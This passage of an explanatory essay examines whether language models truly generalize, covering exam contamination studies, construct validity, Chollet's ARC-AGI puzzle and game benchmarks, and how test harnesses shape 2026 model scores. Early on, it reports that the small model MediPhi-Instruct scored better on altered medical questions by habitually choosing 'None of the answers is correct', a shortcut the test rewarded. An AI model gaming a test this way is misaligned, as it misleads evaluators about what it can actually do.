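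The team found little sign of contamination. If the models had trained on the older exams, the team's estimates of how much they had seen should have been much higher for the 2015 exams than for the 2026 ones, but the estimates showed no such pattern. The drop is therefore unlikely to have happened because the models could no longer use remembered answers. Stricter scoring explains some of it, because a list counted as correct only if it was exactly right. A model that judged each of five statements correctly 90 percent of the time, independently, would get the whole list right only 59 percent of the time. One small model, MediPhi-Instruct, improved on the altered Polish questions because it tended to choose "None of the answers is correct" whatever the question, a shortcut that the altered exam rewarded.

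In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) avoided most of these problems by leaving the answer and the scoring unchanged. He wrote 60 problems in graduate microeconomics, kept them private, and made a second version of each by adding a short passage that looked relevant but was not needed. Thirty-eight models answered every version five times. The models averaged 59 percent on the original problems, and the best scored 83 percent. The added passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. The models also tended to rate the problems with the passage as easier.

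The experiment supports Chollet in one respect. To solve these problems, a model must first judge which economic situation applies, for example whether a spending limit matters, and an irrelevant detail could prompt it to retrieve the wrong method. But irrelevant details distract students too, and Akimitsu tested only models. The best model's 83 percent also shows that it could follow a method through several steps on a problem that had never been public.

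The two studies had different results on whether reasoning models are more robust. Akimitsu found no detectable difference in how much the passage lowered their scores, whereas Bedi and colleagues found that their scores fell far less than other models' when the correct option was removed. Evidently, a model that resists one alteration may not resist another. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that three models were also less accurate on law exam questions when one word in every two to four was misspelled, though the sample was small.

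Taylor Webb, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, went further and invented a new type of test. He adapted a standard IQ puzzle, in which one completes a pattern of shapes, to use patterns of numbers that he had never seen anywhere else. Heaven reports in *Large language models aren't people* (2023) that GPT-3, which came two versions before GPT-4, beat a group of undergraduates on some of Webb's tests. It failed another test that children solve easily, which involved moving gumballs between two bowls with household objects. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, praised the study but objected that numbers make the puzzles easier for a program because it no longer has to interpret an image. GPT-3's success counts against the view that language models can only apply methods to the kinds of question they were trained on, unless the number patterns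 were closer to familiar ones than Webb realized.

### Do exams made for people measure the same thing in machines?

Even if an exam is new and a model answers correctly, the result may mean less than it would for a person. A bar exam is useful because people who pass it usually have other abilities that a lawyer needs, which the exam does not test directly. Nobody can assume that a language model that passes also has those abilities. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor credit the linguist Emily Bender with the point that human tests lack construct validity when given to bots.

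They add that professional exams give too much weight to knowledge of the subject, which is what language models are best at, and too little to practical skills. Martínez argues that GPT-4 had absorbed so much text that it was in effect taking the bar exam with open books, which people aren't allowed to do. He also notes that the exam covers general law rather than the law of any particular state, so it is an imperfect measure even of human lawyers.

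This argument is sound, but it shows only that an exam score is poor evidence of a machine's professional skill, not that the machine lacks the skill. Finding out whether it has the skill requires observing its work. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for a medical study, proposes grading the steps a model takes toward a diagnosis as well as its conclusion. Even a good result would leave Chollet's question open, because a model could also learn professional work from a very large number of examples.

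### Is breadth evidence of intelligence?

Chollet's critics can accept that any single exam proves little and still argue that passing many different exams is evidence of intelligence. GPT-4, which passed the bar exam, could also answer questions on biology, art history and wine. A Microsoft team tried it on a wide range of tasks and claimed in 2023 to have found "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in it. Later that year, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that general intelligence had already arrived, because the leading models could do so many different things.

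One training process at OpenAI produced skill in dozens of fields, including wine, without the developers having to build in knowledge of each one. This is an important difference from Deep Blue, whose makers supplied its chess knowledge.

The developers had, however, trained the model on text that covered those fields. Chollet's March 2023 post anticipated the argument from breadth by extending his objection to "a very large collection of tasks". Even a long list of tasks can be known in advance, and exams come with textbooks, syllabuses and past papers. Success on all of them may therefore reflect how much the training text covered rather than how well the model adapts. Heaven describes Mitchell's response to the Microsoft team, which illustrates this worry. GPT-4 had given a sensible plan for stacking a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. When Mitchell replaced these objects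 with pudding, a marshmallow, a toothpick and a full glass of water, its plan was to balance the glass on the marshmallow.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet why this should matter if a model trained on everything people can do could do all of it, whether or not one calls it intelligent. Chollet replied that nobody can train a model in advance on everything it will meet, because the world keeps changing.

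This is a good reason to test for adaptation separately, but breadth is still relevant. Results on new exams show that models apply what they have learned to unseen questions in many fields, which is at least local generalization in each. Chollet's reply matters most for work without close precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of analyzing the legal consequences of a new technology or court decision, when there is little earlier writing to draw on. An exam with an agreed answer key is poorly suited to testing this kind of analysis.

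## How have scaling proponents replied, and how did AI do on Chollet's own tests?

In 2019 Chollet published his own test of how well machines handle unfamiliar tasks, a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small colored grids, with an input and an output in each pair. The test-taker must then produce the output for a new input. In one public puzzle, the inputs contain green lines on a black background, and the outputs are the same except that every black area completely enclosed by green has turned yellow. Anyone who understands what "enclosed" means can solve it. Other puzzles have other rules, so remembering this one helps little.

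Chollet limited the puzzles to what he calls core knowledge, such as objects, counting and symmetry, which small children have. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the first version's hidden puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent.

In June 2024, Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched a million-dollar prize for solving the puzzles. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Dwarkesh Patel's interview with them for the launch, Chollet said that scaling makes models more useful but not more intelligent, "because skill is not intelligence". Patel answered with the main arguments of those who think scaling produces general ability.

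### The case for scaling

Patel pointed out that people also have prior preparation, since evolution shaped their grasp of space and objects over billions of years and children spend years drilling arithmetic and algebra. He thought it unfair to say that a child has learned algebra but a model has merely memorized it. Chollet agreed that reasoning needs memorized building blocks and that school mostly teaches memorization, but said people differ from models because they can also handle things no one taught them.

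That answers the point about schooling better than the point about evolution. But ARC-AGI does not penalize pretraining, even if Chollet's formula might. His only condition on training in the interview was that nobody should train a model on material meant to anticipate the test.

Patel also argued that models already learn new skills from material in the prompt. Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a dictionary and grammar book for a language that has fewer than 200 speakers and was absent from its training data, and the model could then translate the language. Chollet assumed the model had found a suitable template somewhere in its training data. He gave no evidence for this, and one could dismiss almost any success the same way. His better argument was that ARC-AGI's rules are far simpler than a grammar, so a model that really learned from examples should have solved the puzzles easily.

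Later that month, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, weakened this argument. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, he describes how he had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each puzzle, then chose among them based on whether they reproduced the example pairs. This method solved about half the puzzles in a public set. GPT-4o must have understood something about the new rules, because random programs would almost never work. But it needed thousands of attempts, and Greenblatt supplied the procedure for checking them. Chollet could also count the result in his favor, because he had told Patel that the approaches that worked well on ARC-AGI leaned toward searching for programs.

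Patel's most ambitious argument was that enough stored patterns eventually combine into reasoning. He said that larger models pick up more general patterns, and that creativity may just be interpolation at a higher level. Chollet agreed that interpolation can be creative, that people mix pattern matching with reasoning, and that larger models learn new patterns from less data because they have more reusable pieces to build on. But he denied that more pieces would enable a model to compose a new program for a puzzle unlike anything in its training.

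By this point the disagreement was about what scaled models would be able to do. Patel reported that many believers in scaling also thought models needed to do more computation while working on a problem, but expected this to be fairly easy to add. Chollet replied that this was "everything" rather than a technical detail.

### What Chollet predicted, and what happened

Patel asked Chollet whether a language model that scored 80 percent on ARC-AGI within a year would be on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Chollet said, "Quite possibly, yes", if nobody had trained the model to anticipate the puzzles, but he was "pretty skeptical" that a model would score that high so soon.

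In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, scored 75.7 percent on Chollet's ARC-AGI test within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces, Chollet wrote that o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". He added that scores had taken four years to rise from 0 percent with GPT-3 to 5 percent with GPT-4o.

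Chollet was therefore wrong about the timing, even allowing for the condition he attached to his prediction. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, but ARC Prize publishes those for that purpose, and the test puzzles had different rules. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet denied that o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. In January 2025, he conceded that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning at least some ability to reason through unfamiliar problems.

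ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but used harder puzzles. At least two human testers without training solved each one. The best entry in that year's competition, in which programs run offline on hidden puzzles, scored 24 percent. *ARC Prize 2025* concluded that the reasoning of leading models still depended on how well their knowledge covered the subject, and that this was creating new forms of contamination.

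A year later, ARC-AGI-2 was nearly solved as well. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams scored above 85 percent, the threshold for the grand prize, in the December 4 results. Yi-Chia Chen, competing under the name Fields Model, won with 91.25 percent.

Chollet also predicted in the interview that there would be more software engineers in five years, because the job constantly requires people to deal with novelty. It is too early to check this prediction.

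### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. At each step, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, and then plan.

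The score depends on how many actions the player needs to complete each level, compared with how many people need when they see the game for the first time. A perfect score means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. People can solve all of the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score only 48 percent.

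At launch the best verified model scored 0.51 percent. The table gives later results on games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished. The two columns use different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model, and it controls, among other things, what the model can remember between moves.

| Model | Results published in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
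| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July | 7.8% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July | 30.2% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | December | 81.2% | not given |

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Greg Kamradt reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the situation and planning moves. Chollet had told Patel in 2024 that language models could not compose new solutions like this.

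### Why the harness matters

Sol's low scores puzzled OpenAI's staff, so they investigated ARC Prize's test harness. They found that it deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

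OpenAI then switched on two settings from its own products. One kept the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarized older material when the record grew too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this with Claude Opus 5's 30.2 percent, but the comparison is uneven because Opus 5 earned its score on the unpublished games, which were harder for Sol even with the harness unchanged.

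Chollet responded that he allows general settings available to every customer, but not harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. This follows from his older rule of not crediting a machine for its developers' foresight. Zeng and colleagues' harness shows why he needs the distinction. It makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, it scored about 99 percent on the public games. The harness's engineers had decided how to approach an unknown game, whereas Astra arrived at a similar method without such a harness.

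At its highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 98.6 percent with a different one. Sol had scored 7.8 percent with the standard harness, so most of the improvement from 7.8 to 62.7 percent must have come from the model, unless ARC Prize changed the standard harness substantially in between. The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, therefore overstates the harness's role.

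The harness that preserves reasoning is fairer for comparing machines with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a move ago, and few would do well if they had to rely on notes alone. The standard harness is more useful for comparing companies' models under equal conditions.

### Was scaling enough?

Scaling's supporters can say these results show that models have become efficient at acquiring new skills, as they predicted. Chollet's supporters can say that pretraining alone never achieved this, and that models also needed reinforcement learning and reasoning at test time.

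Results on ARC-AGI-1 support Chollet's view of pretraining. Models grew enormously between 2020 and 2024, yet their scores rose by only five points. In the same period, Jack Cole reached about 35 percent with a tiny model with 240 million parameters. He trained it on millions of artificial puzzles, then trained it further on each test puzzle as it came up. Chollet said the model scored only 1 or 2 percent without this last step. In its review of 2025, ARC Prize ranked the arrival of reasoning systems alongside the invention of language models.

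But Chollet also told Patel, more broadly, that scaling up deep learning, the training of large neural networks, "will not lead to AGI", and that adding adaptation would not be straightforward. Yet o3 arrived six months later, and it was still a pretrained neural network. Patel's scaling supporters had described nearly this combination of reinforcement learning and extra computation on top of a large pretrained model, and they were right about how soon it would work.

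Both sides agree that the newest models can learn unfamiliar games in few actions, but they disagree about why. The scores are not enough to identify the cause, because the leading systems combine all of the proposed causes. A better test would be to give the same reinforcement learning to models with very different amounts of pretraining and compare how quickly they learn new games.

### What action counts leave out

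Counting actions measures how much experience a player needs within a game, but not the priors the player brought to it, and Chollet's definition requires both. Suppose two players each finish a new game in 50 moves, but one has practiced on thousands of similar games. They get the same ARC-AGI-3 score, but by Chollet's definition the one without the practice is more intelligent.

ARC Prize tries to limit this problem by using only core knowledge and keeping the test games unpublished. But it also published 25 games that show developers the format, and a company could build many more like them for training. If OpenAI did this, Astra would still have had to work out each hidden game's rules, but the games would have demanded less generalization. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, complains in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that outsiders know little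 about how the system works. He says its symbolic models of the games vindicate his views, but that the key question is how robust the ability is.

Another way to judge efficiency is to restrict the training data. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small network from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, with the answers to the test items hidden. The network solved 44 percent of a public set from ARC-AGI-1 and 7 percent of one from ARC-AGI-2. Vakde argues that ARC-AGI remains unsolved as a test of data efficiency, excluding language models and methods that rely on large amounts of artificial data. This is close to Chollet's 2019 recommendation to compare systems with similar priors. By this measure, machines are much further from human performance than Astra's score suggests.

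### New versions and the question of invention

When a model nearly solves one version of ARC-AGI, ARC Prize releases a harder one, which invites the complaint that Chollet keeps moving the goalposts, much like the older "AI effect" complaint about chess. When the third version appeared, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described the first two as effectively saturated and reported that every leading model scored below 1 percent on the new one.

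ARC Prize defends changing its tests on the grounds that the series measures the remaining gap between AI and people, so the tests have to change as the gap does. Chollet similarly wrote in the o3 report that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, a new version is legitimate as long as ordinary people can do it.

Chollet has also changed his mind in response to results, which someone determined to deny progress would not do. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), he said after Astra's results that progress was twice as fast as he had expected, and he brought forward his forecast for AGI.

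He did not go as far as Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who launched Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026) objects in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that Astra has not yet shown open-ended invention or reliable human-level ability across real life.

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, a test of invention, in early 2027. Faisal reports that its tasks will require new ideas and not just the application of known ones. The complaint about moving goalposts is stronger against this test than against the earlier ones. AI's failures on the earlier tests were embarrassing because untrained people found those tests easy, but most people rarely invent anything. As Patel said in 2024, most humans cannot come up with new theorems either. If ordinary people also fail ARC-AGI-4, a machine's failure will not show that it lacks the general intelligence people have.

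AI has solved problems that defeated expert mathematicians. The organizers of ARC Prize point to OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and to Levent Alpöge's proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. No model could have retrieved these proofs from its training data, because nobody had found them. They are strong evidence against the view that language models only retrieve stored solutions, although the models may have built the proofs from known techniques.

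The proofs are weaker evidence about efficiency because mathematicians had already stated the problems precisely, and a system can attempt a proof many times and discard whatever fails a check. The organizers likewise credit AI with working exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalized them, but they want ARC-AGI-4 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas itself.
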